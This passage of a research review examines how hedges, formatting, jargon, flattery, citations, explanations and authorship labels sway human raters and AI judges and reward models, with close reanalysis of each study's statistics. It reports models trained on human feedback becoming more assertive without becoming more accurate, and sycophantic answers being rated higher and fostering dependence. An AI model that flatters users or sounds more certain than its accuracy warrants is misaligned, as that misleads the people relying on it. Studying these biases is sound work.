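In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by editing only the start of each answer. They recruited 404 crowd workers to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Most participants saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

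A control group saw AI answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, the researchers replaced that word in half the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth saw no AI answers. The rest of the text was identical, though removing the explicit verdict may have made the hedged answers slightly harder to read. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

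| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Own final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge group differed significantly from the control group on all four measures, and the impersonal hedge group on none. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their desire to use the system, so these results don't show that only first-person hedges have an effect. Within the impersonal group, hedging lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a bigger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%, not significant).

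The researchers excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, using criteria set in advance. The results therefore describe fairly careful crowd workers, and people who skim might not notice an opening phrase.

### Effects on belief

Hedges lower people's belief in an answer. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, confidence in the AI's answer averaged 3.88 without a hedge and 3.44 with one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also found that hedges lowered belief, using other questions and models. They showed 179 people answers of three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

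Each step up in stated confidence raised people's estimates, with a Bayes factor above 100 in all three versions of the experiment. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Values above 100 are very strong evidence that the effect exists, but they don't measure its size.

The longer answers also differed in content, because the models had to explain why they were or weren't sure. One hedged explanation of a physics answer gave a poor reason for doubting option A, then named option D as correct. A careful reader should trust that answer less, regardless of its opening phrase. The shortest answers didn't have this problem because they contained only the phrase and the chosen option. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote an existing explanation to sound more or less sure. This kept more of the content the same, and the overall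 pattern was similar.

Stated certainty can be useful if it matches the chance that an answer is right. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability for its answer, such as a hedged answer when the probability was low. Participants never saw this probability. The researchers then calculated the average gap between people's confidence and the accuracy of the answers.

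For GPT-3.5, the gap was 0.26 with the model's ordinary explanations and 0.15 with matched wording. The second figure overstates the improvement because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the gap was 0.20, which is still smaller than 0.26.

A hedge can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Certainty accounted for 12% of the variation left after removing the other effects in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.12). But the gap was only about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, and the low-certainty cases may have been harder.

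The way a system presents its uncertainty also affects how people respond. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for the output as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) didn't lower their confidence, and it increased their agreement with the AI.

### Effects on reliance

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the answers. They showed 25 people 106 trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on confident phrases nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

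Participants relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", nearly 90% of the time. A plain answer already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" barely increases reliance, while adding "I'm not sure" reduces it a lot. An experiment that compares only confident answers with hedged ones can't show this difference, so a plain version is worth including.

In a longer game, groups of 25 people saw full answers over 50 rounds and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. After each round they learned whether they had chosen well. When correct answers always came with confident phrases and wrong answers always came with hedges, people chose correctly 97% of the time.

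Another group saw five wrong answers with confident phrases during the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, 66% of the confident answers were correct, and people relied on 81% of them. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but I don't think the scoring supports that. Someone who knows nothing about the capitals gains an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points by relying on a confident answer, so their best strategy is to rely on all of them.

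The later rounds provide better evidence of harm. The wording was accurate again in the last 30 rounds, but this group still chose correctly only 86% of the time, while a group that had seen five correct answers with hedges recovered to 98%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, less reliance made people more accurate, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. On wrong AI answers, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. On correct ones, it lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If q is the share of AI answers that are correct, the hedge changes accuracy by

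8.4 × (1 − q) − 3.0 × q

percentage points. This is positive only when q is below about 74%. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives 57%. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI. But they suggest that adding hedges at random to a system that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate. Hedging only the doubtful answers should work much better.

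These reactions may not hold for every language or subject. Zhou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both recruited only people in the United States. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of the certainty markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers were hedges, while 80% of those in its Mandarin answers were strong expressions of confidence. Raters used to frequent hedges may see less doubt in each one. Confidence also doesn't always persuade. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes people rejecting an AI's confident judgments when it accuses someone.

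### Effects on preference

The phrase experiments provide much less evidence about preference, because participants weren't asked which answer was better. The closest measure is their desire to use the system, which first-person hedges lowered by 0.34 points on a 5-point scale. One participant in that group complained that the system was "very non-committal". Participants' general belief that the system was trustworthy barely changed, at 3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with them.

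Existing preference labels suggest that raters dislike hedges. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In paired comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain answers. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking stated confidence.

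However, this evidence is confounded. When the same researchers asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confidently worded ones. If the hedged answers in the preference datasets were also less accurate, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject them more often.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical patterns for AI advice. The most authoritative pattern, called Oracle, improved people's accuracy the most, but people didn't prefer it to the more contemplative patterns. The pattern they liked most produced no reliable gain in accuracy.

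A direct test would have raters score four versions of each answer, combining correct or incorrect content with plain or hedged wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which studies reward models, proposes a ranking that would also suit human raters. A correct plain answer should score at least as high as a correct hedged one, followed by a wrong hedged answer and then a wrong plain one. If raters gave these versions 4.2, 3.7, 2.5 and 3.0 respectively, they would still favour correct answers, but hedging would lower the score by 0.5 points even on wrong answers, where doubt was justified. A model trained on these scores would learn to stop hedging.

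*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write 50 versions of the same answer at five levels of confidence. At the lowest level, the model was told to refuse to reply. A rating experiment that used all five levels would mix hedging with refusal, as the cautious instruction did.

### From ratings to training

If raters penalise hedges, training on their labels could make models sound more certain without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence for this. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere also fine-tuned on preference scores but without the same reinforcement learning, sounded the least assertive. The two models differ in many other ways, including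 size and training data.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions within the same model families. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than confident phrases, and the versions trained with human feedback did the reverse. A GPT-3 version fine-tuned only on example answers resembled the base version, which suggests that the later stage, training with human feedback, caused the shift. They couldn't separate the two stages for Llama 2.

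They also tested an open reward model on phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer attached. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. People had relied on plain and confident phrases about equally, so the reward model's scores didn't simply match their reactions. Unfinished sentences are unusual input for a reward model, which may have affected the scores.

The penalty for hedging also appears with complete answers and newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, every reward model scored directly stated wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

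## Do length, formatting, jargon and flattery sway raters when the content is fixed?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether bullet points, technical words and compliments sway raters, and compared people's choices with those of seven models. Unlike hedges, these features usually don't indicate how far to trust an answer, so a rater who cared only about content would ignore them.

### What people and models preferred

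GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair by double rewriting. Three raters judged each pair, and each had to pick an answer or call a tie and give a short reason. For vagueness, the raters were the researchers themselves.

Four of the seven models were reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference labels, called Skywork, so their results aren't independent. The other three, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were model judges. The table shows the skew rates of people and of the reward models, and how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority (the miscalibration rate).

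| Perturbed response | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured | About 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| More flattering | About 50% | Similar, a little lower | 40.6% |
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 44% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Vaguer | Under a third | About 61% | Over 50% |

The average miscalibration rate was 39.4%. (The "under 44%" and "under a third" are limits implied by the averages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.)

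The human percentages seem to leave out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. For length, 89 pairs had a clear winner, and 33.7% is 30 out of 89. For jargon, 20.9% is 19 out of 91. With those pairs left out, the 95% intervals run from about 24% to 44% for length, 13% to 29% for jargon and 83% to 96% for structure. All three exclude 50%, so these raters did tend to like structure and dislike jargon and extra length.

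In the 85 comparisons with a clear winner, the flattering response won about 50% of the time, with an interval of roughly 39% to 61%. Raters may have been indifferent to flattery, or they may have favored or disfavored it by as much as three to two.

Majority votes also make preferences look stronger than they are. If each rater had an 80% chance of picking the structured answer, a majority of three raters would pick it 90% of the time.

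### How much of the disagreement is the models' fault?

A miscalibration rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two sides would disagree by chance. Suppose reward models pick the jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9% of the time, with no connection between their choices. They would disagree on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. The actual rate was over 50%, so knowing which jargon-filled answers people liked wouldn't have helped anyone predict which ones the reward models liked. For structure, the same calculation gives 19%, compared with an actual rate of 12.6%. Most of the agreement about structure comes from both sides choosing the structured answer nearly every time.

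The human majority can also be an unreliable standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures imply that all three raters chose the same answer in 57% of the vagueness pairs, 42% of the structure pairs and 32% of the jargon pairs, but only 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three raters choosing between two answers at random would all agree 25% of the time, and less often if they sometimes called a tie.

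For flattery, the majority verdict on each pair was close to random. No model could match random verdicts much more than half the time, so a good part of the 40.6% is probably noise in the human labels. The length raters were no more consistent from pair to pair, though as a group they tended to prefer the shorter answer.

Overall, the model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. This large gap makes the model judges' results harder to attribute to noise. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness.

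### Did the content really stay fixed?

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate each property with a pair of short answers about exercise. In the length pair, the base response says exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training, and a claim about cortisol, a stress hormone. It also says people "may experience" the benefits and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification".

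So the longer answer also contains new advice, a hedge and some jargon, any of which could affect its ratings.

The two responses in the jargon pair cover the same topic but make slightly different claims. The base response says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The perturbed one mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The second term means the breakdown of fat, so it adds a claim about how people lose weight. The flattering version praises the user's "insightful question" but drops the base response's mention of research.

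The structure pair is much better controlled. Both versions list better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, but only one numbers them. This makes the 90% figure easier to believe than the others.

The instruction asked GPT-4o to make the answer "more structured", which could mean several things. In a longer answer, GPT-4o could have added headings or put the points in a better order as well as adding bullets, and raters would be right to reward a better order. The printed instruction for reversing the change is also a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, because removing only flattery would have left both answers equally structured, and raters would be unlikely to have preferred one of them 90% of the time.

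The published vagueness example has a more serious flaw, which is that the two responses also differ in format. The base response is prose about research on clarification questions and names specific models such as BERT. The vague response is a list of eight short headings, such as "Data Utilization". The reward models chose the vague response, but they may have been rewarding the list, since they chose structured answers 89.5% of the time in the other test. The researchers preferred the specific answer even though it had no list, so their dislike of vagueness looks a little stronger.

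Raters' dislike of extra length here needn't contradict Wu and Aji's results. Wu and Aji's longer answers had room for more useful advice, whereas GPT-4o was lengthening a finished answer and had less to add. Raters may like extra length when it helps and find it tiresome otherwise.

### Rewritten pairs compared with ordinary training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 unaltered pairs of answers from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

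In the rewritten pairs, people chose the structured answer about 90% of the time, a much stronger preference for structure than in the other data. They strongly disliked jargon, choosing the answer with it 21% of the time, although the other data showed a slight preference for it. For length, flattery and vagueness, the link with people's choices was about the same in both kinds of data.

A property is more noticeable in edited pairs, which could explain the result for structure. But being more noticeable doesn't make raters dislike a property they otherwise like, so confounding seems a more likely explanation for the jargon result. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms often comes from a model with more knowledge of the subject, or responds to someone who used those terms first. Double rewriting keeps the knowledge roughly the same and makes the text harder to read, and the comparison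 answer used deliberately simple language.

The two sets of pairs also had different questions and different raters. Skywork merges several public datasets, while the rewritten pairs used single-sentence questions that a general audience could follow. The 21% therefore applies to lay readers, and a cardiologist reading about blood pressure might well prefer "systolic" to a long paraphrase.

### Training the preference away

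The same kind of edit can also correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the unwanted property. They used GPT-4o to add that property to the losing answer, then returned the pair to the training data with the same winner. A reward model trained on 500 to 1,000 such examples should learn, for example, that extra jargon doesn't make a bad answer better.

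The average gap between the skew rates of reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

The improvement came almost entirely from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length, it fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The reward models learned to choose the longer answer less often (about 45% of the time instead of 60%), but they hardly got better at predicting which longer answers people would like.

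For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both changes could be due to chance, but we should expect this method to cause a rise. It penalizes a property whether or not people like it. The reward models' preference for structure already matched people's exactly, so training them to reduce it could only move them away from the human answers. A developer who uses this method should therefore first measure the human preference, or decide on other grounds that people are wrong.

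### Adding citations

Citations are a good property to test because an experimenter can add them without changing the text. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The system cut each answer to at most three sentences and showed it with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group.

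Some participants saw citations that were the top Google results for the answer, while others saw irrelevant web addresses taken from other people's questions. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants could see an address only by hovering over its number.

| Citations | Average trust (1–10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, and four more added only 0.07, which was not significant. Participants asked their own questions, so no two groups rated the same answers, but random assignment should have made the questions similar on average. The text had no way of reacting to the citations, because the system found them after ChatGPT had finished writing. (The search did cause a short delay, which might have made those answers seem more carefully researched.)

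Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their data don't support this well. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points over no citations, and random citations scored 0.268 lower than relevant ones. That leaves random citations 0.126 points above no citations, with a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the difference could easily be zero. Their direct comparison covers only random citations that someone had checked, and those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below answers with no citations.

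The penalty for random citations is puzzling. Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and without checking they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. If random citations mattered only when participants checked them, a gap of 0.27 across all answers would require a drop of about 2.7 points on the checked ones, but the 7.55 average is only about 0.6 below the average for answers with relevant citations. Participants also didn't become less trusting of later answers after checking a random citation.

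More likely, the random group happened to contain less trusting people. The analysis treated each participant's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look significant. The main result, a 0.394-point effect of citations, also stops being significant if two ratings by the same person have a correlation above about 0.44. Citations probably raise trust a little, since both groups that saw them gave higher ratings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

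People also trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may not be the cause, since people are more likely to check answers they already doubt.

Studies of votes on real answers disagree about whether citations must be relevant to help an answer win. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones, while in *SciArena* (2025), where the voters were researchers, irrelevant citations counted against an answer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that voters who could open the sources preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations.

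### Longer explanations

In several experiments, researchers added explanations to answers and measured whether people believed the answers. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations of three lengths, the longer ones made people more confident in both correct and incorrect answers, but no better at telling them apart.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in people's own decisions. Participants who saw an explanation relied more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time with an explanation, less often than without one. They also rated answers with explanations more highly, and one participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete".

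*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations that most convinced people that an answer was correct also left them worst at spotting wrong answers. One format avoided this. People found it helpful in 72.4% of cases, and in those cases they also judged the answers most accurately. An explanation can therefore be both popular and useful, but its popularity is poor evidence that it is useful.

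Explanations also affect trust more when people can compare answers. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who saw answers alone trusted them about equally whatever kind of explanation came with them, but when they could compare several answers, they trusted the ones with explanations more. Preference labels come from comparisons, so the raters who produce them may favor explanations more than ordinary users do.

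None of these experiments tests padding alone, because an explanation adds claims and reasons. A stricter test would only restate the answer's existing points. If raters preferred the repetitive version, extra content couldn't be the reason.

### Flattery and taking the user's side

Raters split evenly over flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which doesn't fit well with other experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, whether they read a hypothetical chat or talked to the model live. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

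Part of the difference may be that people enjoy validation much more when it's directed at them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowd raters hadn't written the opinionated questions, while people in the live study received the validation themselves.

Sycophantic answers can also differ from other answers in what they recommend. If one answer tells a user they were right to argue with a friend and another suggests apologising, people may prefer the first because of its verdict. Adding flattering words to identical advice might have a much smaller effect, so the 9% is a poor estimate of the effect of tone alone.

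The amount of flattery matters too. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers about conflicts in their personal lives or at work. The answers had five levels of flattery, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Quality ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the openly sycophantic ones. In most conditions, people didn't find the most flattering answers the warmest either.

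A two-version test can miss a curve like this. If one response is neutral and the other is slightly too flattering, raters might score them equally even though they respond to flattery in all other amounts. GPT-4o was told to be more agreeable without being "over the top", but it probably went further in some pairs than in others. Some answers may have become pleasantly supportive and others annoying, which would bring the average close to 50%.

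### The same model with a different description

An experimenter can also change what people are told about a model before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with a chatbot: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a page that gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

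The page often misdescribed the model. The researchers ranked three GPT models and three Claude models from weakest to strongest within each family and paired every model with every description in its family, so a person using GPT-3.5 could be told it was GPT-5. One third of the participants had an oversold model, one third an undersold model and one third an accurate description.

Before using the chatbot, the oversold group expected more of it than the undersold group did. Perceived intelligence averaged 5.46 in the oversold group and 4.79 in the undersold group on a 7-point scale. Usefulness and ease of use averaged 4.21 and 3.96 on a 5-point scale. The gaps were 0.66 and 0.43 standard deviations, which are moderate effects. The paper's description of the procedure places this first survey before the page about the model, in which case the page couldn't have caused the gap. But a gap of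 this size would be very unlikely by chance, so the description is probably wrong.

Morabito and colleagues report that people expected more from a model described as better, and that the gap in ratings narrowed but didn't fully close after they had used it. The oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. The paper doesn't give group averages for the ratings after use, so the size of any lasting effect is unknown.

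The interface and the tasks were the same for everyone, but the models weren't. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used one of the two weakest models, and the other 18 used a middle one. In the undersold group, 36 used one of the strongest models and 18 used a middle one. Only the 18 people in each group who used a middle model provide a comparison in which the description changed and the model didn't.

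This imbalance biases the comparison against the researchers' conclusion, because the oversold group had worse models and should have rated them lower. If they still rated their models higher, the description must have had some lasting effect. But the imbalance also helps explain why the gap narrowed, since many people in the oversold group ended up with a weak model.

The researchers also found that the more a description undersold a model, the more people's ratings rose after use. This held after adjusting for which model people actually used, but it doesn't show that descriptions had a lasting effect, because the same pattern would appear without one. If everyone ended up rating the same model 4.0, ratings that started at 3.8 would rise by 0.2 and ratings that started at 4.2 would fall by 0.2.

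The strength of the real model significantly affected the quality of people's work, but the descriptions did not. The quality of their work also did not predict how their impression of the model changed, while whether the model had met their expectations was a strong predictor. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, which is about as weakly as the human raters agreed with each other. Noisy scores can hide relationships, so the quality of the work may matter more than it appears to.

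Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data measure raters' expectations at least as much as they measure the models. This goes too far, because their participants rated a whole session with one chatbot and never compared two answers. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't be swayed by how that model was promoted, unless they recognise its style.

### Which findings have the strongest human evidence?

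The table ranks the properties by how confident one can be that people respond to the property itself, from most to least.

| Property | How people respond | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Strongly in favour | One experiment with 95 usable pairs, and "more structured" could include a better order |
| Explanations | More belief, whether the answer is right or wrong | Mostly belief and reliance, not preference, and explanations add content |
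| Jargon | Clearly against | One experiment, with lay raters and deliberately simple text as the alternative |
| Vagueness | Clearly against | The raters were the three researchers, who knew what they were testing |
| Citations | Slightly more trust | The analysis ignored that each person gave ten ratings, and random citations may do nothing |
| Length | Against padding, in favour of longer answers with more advice | Raters rarely agreed on individual pairs, and length came with new content |
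| Flattery | Mixed | Depends on the dose, on who receives it and on whether the verdict changes |
| Description of the model | Higher expectations before use | The lasting effect has no reported size |
| Markdown and emojis | Unknown | Controlled tests with human raters seem to be missing |

The order of some of the middle rows is debatable. Vagueness, for example, had the highest agreement between raters and would rank above jargon if independent experts had done the rating.

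The last row is the easiest gap to fill, because a short program can add bold type, headings or emojis to an answer without changing its words. Having raters judge five versions of each of 200 answers would show which kind of formatting they like and whether bullet points contribute to their strong preference for structure.

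## Do model judges respond to the same properties as people?

A model judge could test bullet points, headings and emojis across hundreds of answers in an afternoon. If its ratings depended on the same properties as people's, this would be a cheap way to learn what human raters respond to. Several research groups have checked whether they do, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment the property tested affected only the model judges' ratings, in another it affected both model and human ratings, and in a third it affected only human ratings.

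### Why both groups need the same pairs

Suppose a model judge gives an answer 6 out of 10, but only 4.5 once the answer carries a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. This looks like a flaw, since the answer itself hasn't changed. But people might lower their ratings too, and someone who can't check the answer has some reason to. The model departs from people only if its shift differs from theirs:

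(model's score with the note − without it) − (people's rating with the note − without it)

If the note lowers both people's and the model's scores by 1.5 points, the departure is zero. If it lowers people's scores by 1.5 points and leaves the model's unchanged, the departure is 1.5 points, even though many developers would call the model the better judge.

Showing that a model and people respond differently requires testing the difference between their shifts. Finding that only the model's shift is statistically significant isn't enough, because a model usually judges far more answers, which makes its standard error smaller. Suppose the model's shift is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.05, and the people's shift is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.15. Only the model's shift is significant, but the difference between the two shifts is 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.16, so the model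 and the people may well respond identically.

People and model judges also need to be asked the same question and shown the answers in the same way. The experiments by Wu and Aji and by Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this, so we can say that GPT-4 penalised planted errors more than crowd raters did, and that model judges favoured flattery more than people did.

### Notes that moved the models

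Xu and colleagues tested notes like the one about reviewers. They had seven model judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without changes to the answers. The questions came from nine public test sets covering maths, common sense, medicine and other subjects. Some changes added notes about reviewers' opinions, the author's social identity or the answer's editing history. Others added citations, or marks indicating that citations were missing. Each change had a favourable and an unfavourable version.

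Three computer science graduate students also compared 250 altered answers, covering four kinds of change, with the originals on a 5-point scale. The table shows their average ratings of overall quality next to the score changes of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that was one of the more easily swayed judges.

| What was added | Llama, unfavourable version | Llama, favourable version | People (3 = equal) |
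|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | −1.56 | −0.46 | 2.97 |
| Author's social identity | −0.94 | −0.19 | 2.98 |
| Citations, or complaints about missing ones | −0.79 | +0.02 | 2.96 |
| Editing history | −0.57 | +0.77 | 2.99 |

The students' ratings passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 points, while all seven judges gave lower scores after unfavourable changes. The average drop across all kinds of unfavourable change ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable changes had little effect on average, but a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama's score by almost half a point. Perhaps Llama treated any such note as an attempt to influence the score.

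Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges overreact to notes that people disregard. The evidence that people disregard them is weaker than it looks, because the students and the models did different tasks. The students saw the original and the altered answer together. One of their questions was whether the altered version preserved the original's factual claims, which it did, since the wording was the same. The models saw one version at a time and rated its quality. A student who saw only an answer "provided by a known extremist" might have marked it down too.

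The human averages also combine favourable and unfavourable notes, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. The margin is fairly generous too, since a shift of 0.30 on a 5-point scale, which is 4 points wide, corresponds to about 0.68 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1's average drop of 0.36 would fall well inside that margin, though Llama's drop of 1.56 would not.

The models may also not have seen the question. The method section describes a prompt that contains the question and the answer, but the printed prompts contain only the answer. Without the question, a model has little to base its judgment on except the answer's style and any notes, so it would naturally give the notes more weight.

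Xu and colleagues also examined activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text as it processes it, in three of the smaller judges. Each kind of unfavourable note shifted the activations in its own consistent direction. When the researchers added that shift to the activations for an answer with no note, the score fell as though the note were there. Subtracting the shift from the activations for an answer with a note brought the score back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

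These activations also help predict which answers a judge will mark down. A simple predictor using them could tell an answer that Llama scored fairly from one that it marked down 82% of the time on three test sets it hadn't seen. A language model that read only the text was right about 63% of the time. The lower scores are therefore systematic, and a developer could use the activations to flag doubtful verdicts. But this doesn't show whether the judge differs from people, because a model that perfectly imitated a person who dislikes extremists would also need an internal reaction to the word.

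### A label that moved both

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models much more similar tasks. The tasks used answers to 150 health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o, which had to match the professionals' length and format. Each answer carried the label "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who had written it. Forty people without medical backgrounds each read 12 answers and rated how much they trusted each one on 5-point scales. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

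| Who wrote the answer | Trust when labelled human | Trust when labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Overall, the human label raised trust from 3.67 to 3.80, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The real author had a larger effect, as people trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points more than the professionals'.

The paper gives two sets of statistics for these effects. The label's effect is larger and more significant in the text (p < 0.001, effect size 0.39) than in the results table (p = 0.01, effect size 0.23). The table fits the averages better. Treating the 480 ratings as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the label, so the effect is probably real but small. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the later paper, had already reported both effects. Their experiment, like the later one, used eye-tracking with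 40 people, so it may not be independent evidence.

Eight model judges, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the same trust questions. All eight trusted answers more when they were labeled as human, and most of the differences were significant. All eight also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. Both effects therefore had the same direction in the models as in people, but this doesn't show that they were the same size.

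Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when the answer was labelled as human-written, and at the answer itself more often when it was labelled as AI-written. This suggests that they read more sceptically when they thought a machine was the author, but it doesn't prove that the extra reading lowered their trust.

Sun and colleagues looked for something similar in six open models. "Attention" in a language model is a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation. Since the label is much shorter than the answer, they calculated the attention per token in each part and compared the two:

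log(attention per token in the label / attention per token in the answer)

A value above zero means the label received more attention per token. The value was above zero under both labels and higher under the human label, which resembles the gaze result. The models' probabilities were also spread more evenly over the five possible scores under the AI label, so their scores were less certain.

However, the resemblance may not mean much. As a control, the researchers replaced the label with a meaningless "[TAG]", which got the most attention of all. Since "[TAG]" names no author, strong attention to a label can't simply reflect trust in the author. The researchers also caution that a model's attention differs from a person's gaze.

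### A label that moved only people

Nahar and colleagues also used authorship labels, but asked people whether comments on news articles were logical. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 among people who saw no label and 3.35 among people who believed that a human had written them. The AI label barely changed the rating, which averaged 2.53. Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label.

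The human label made people much worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. They rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points higher with the human label.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. No two labels produced significantly different ratings of logic after correction for multiple comparisons. But the models weren't generally better than people at spotting fallacies. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. People who saw no labels did at least as well as Gemini.

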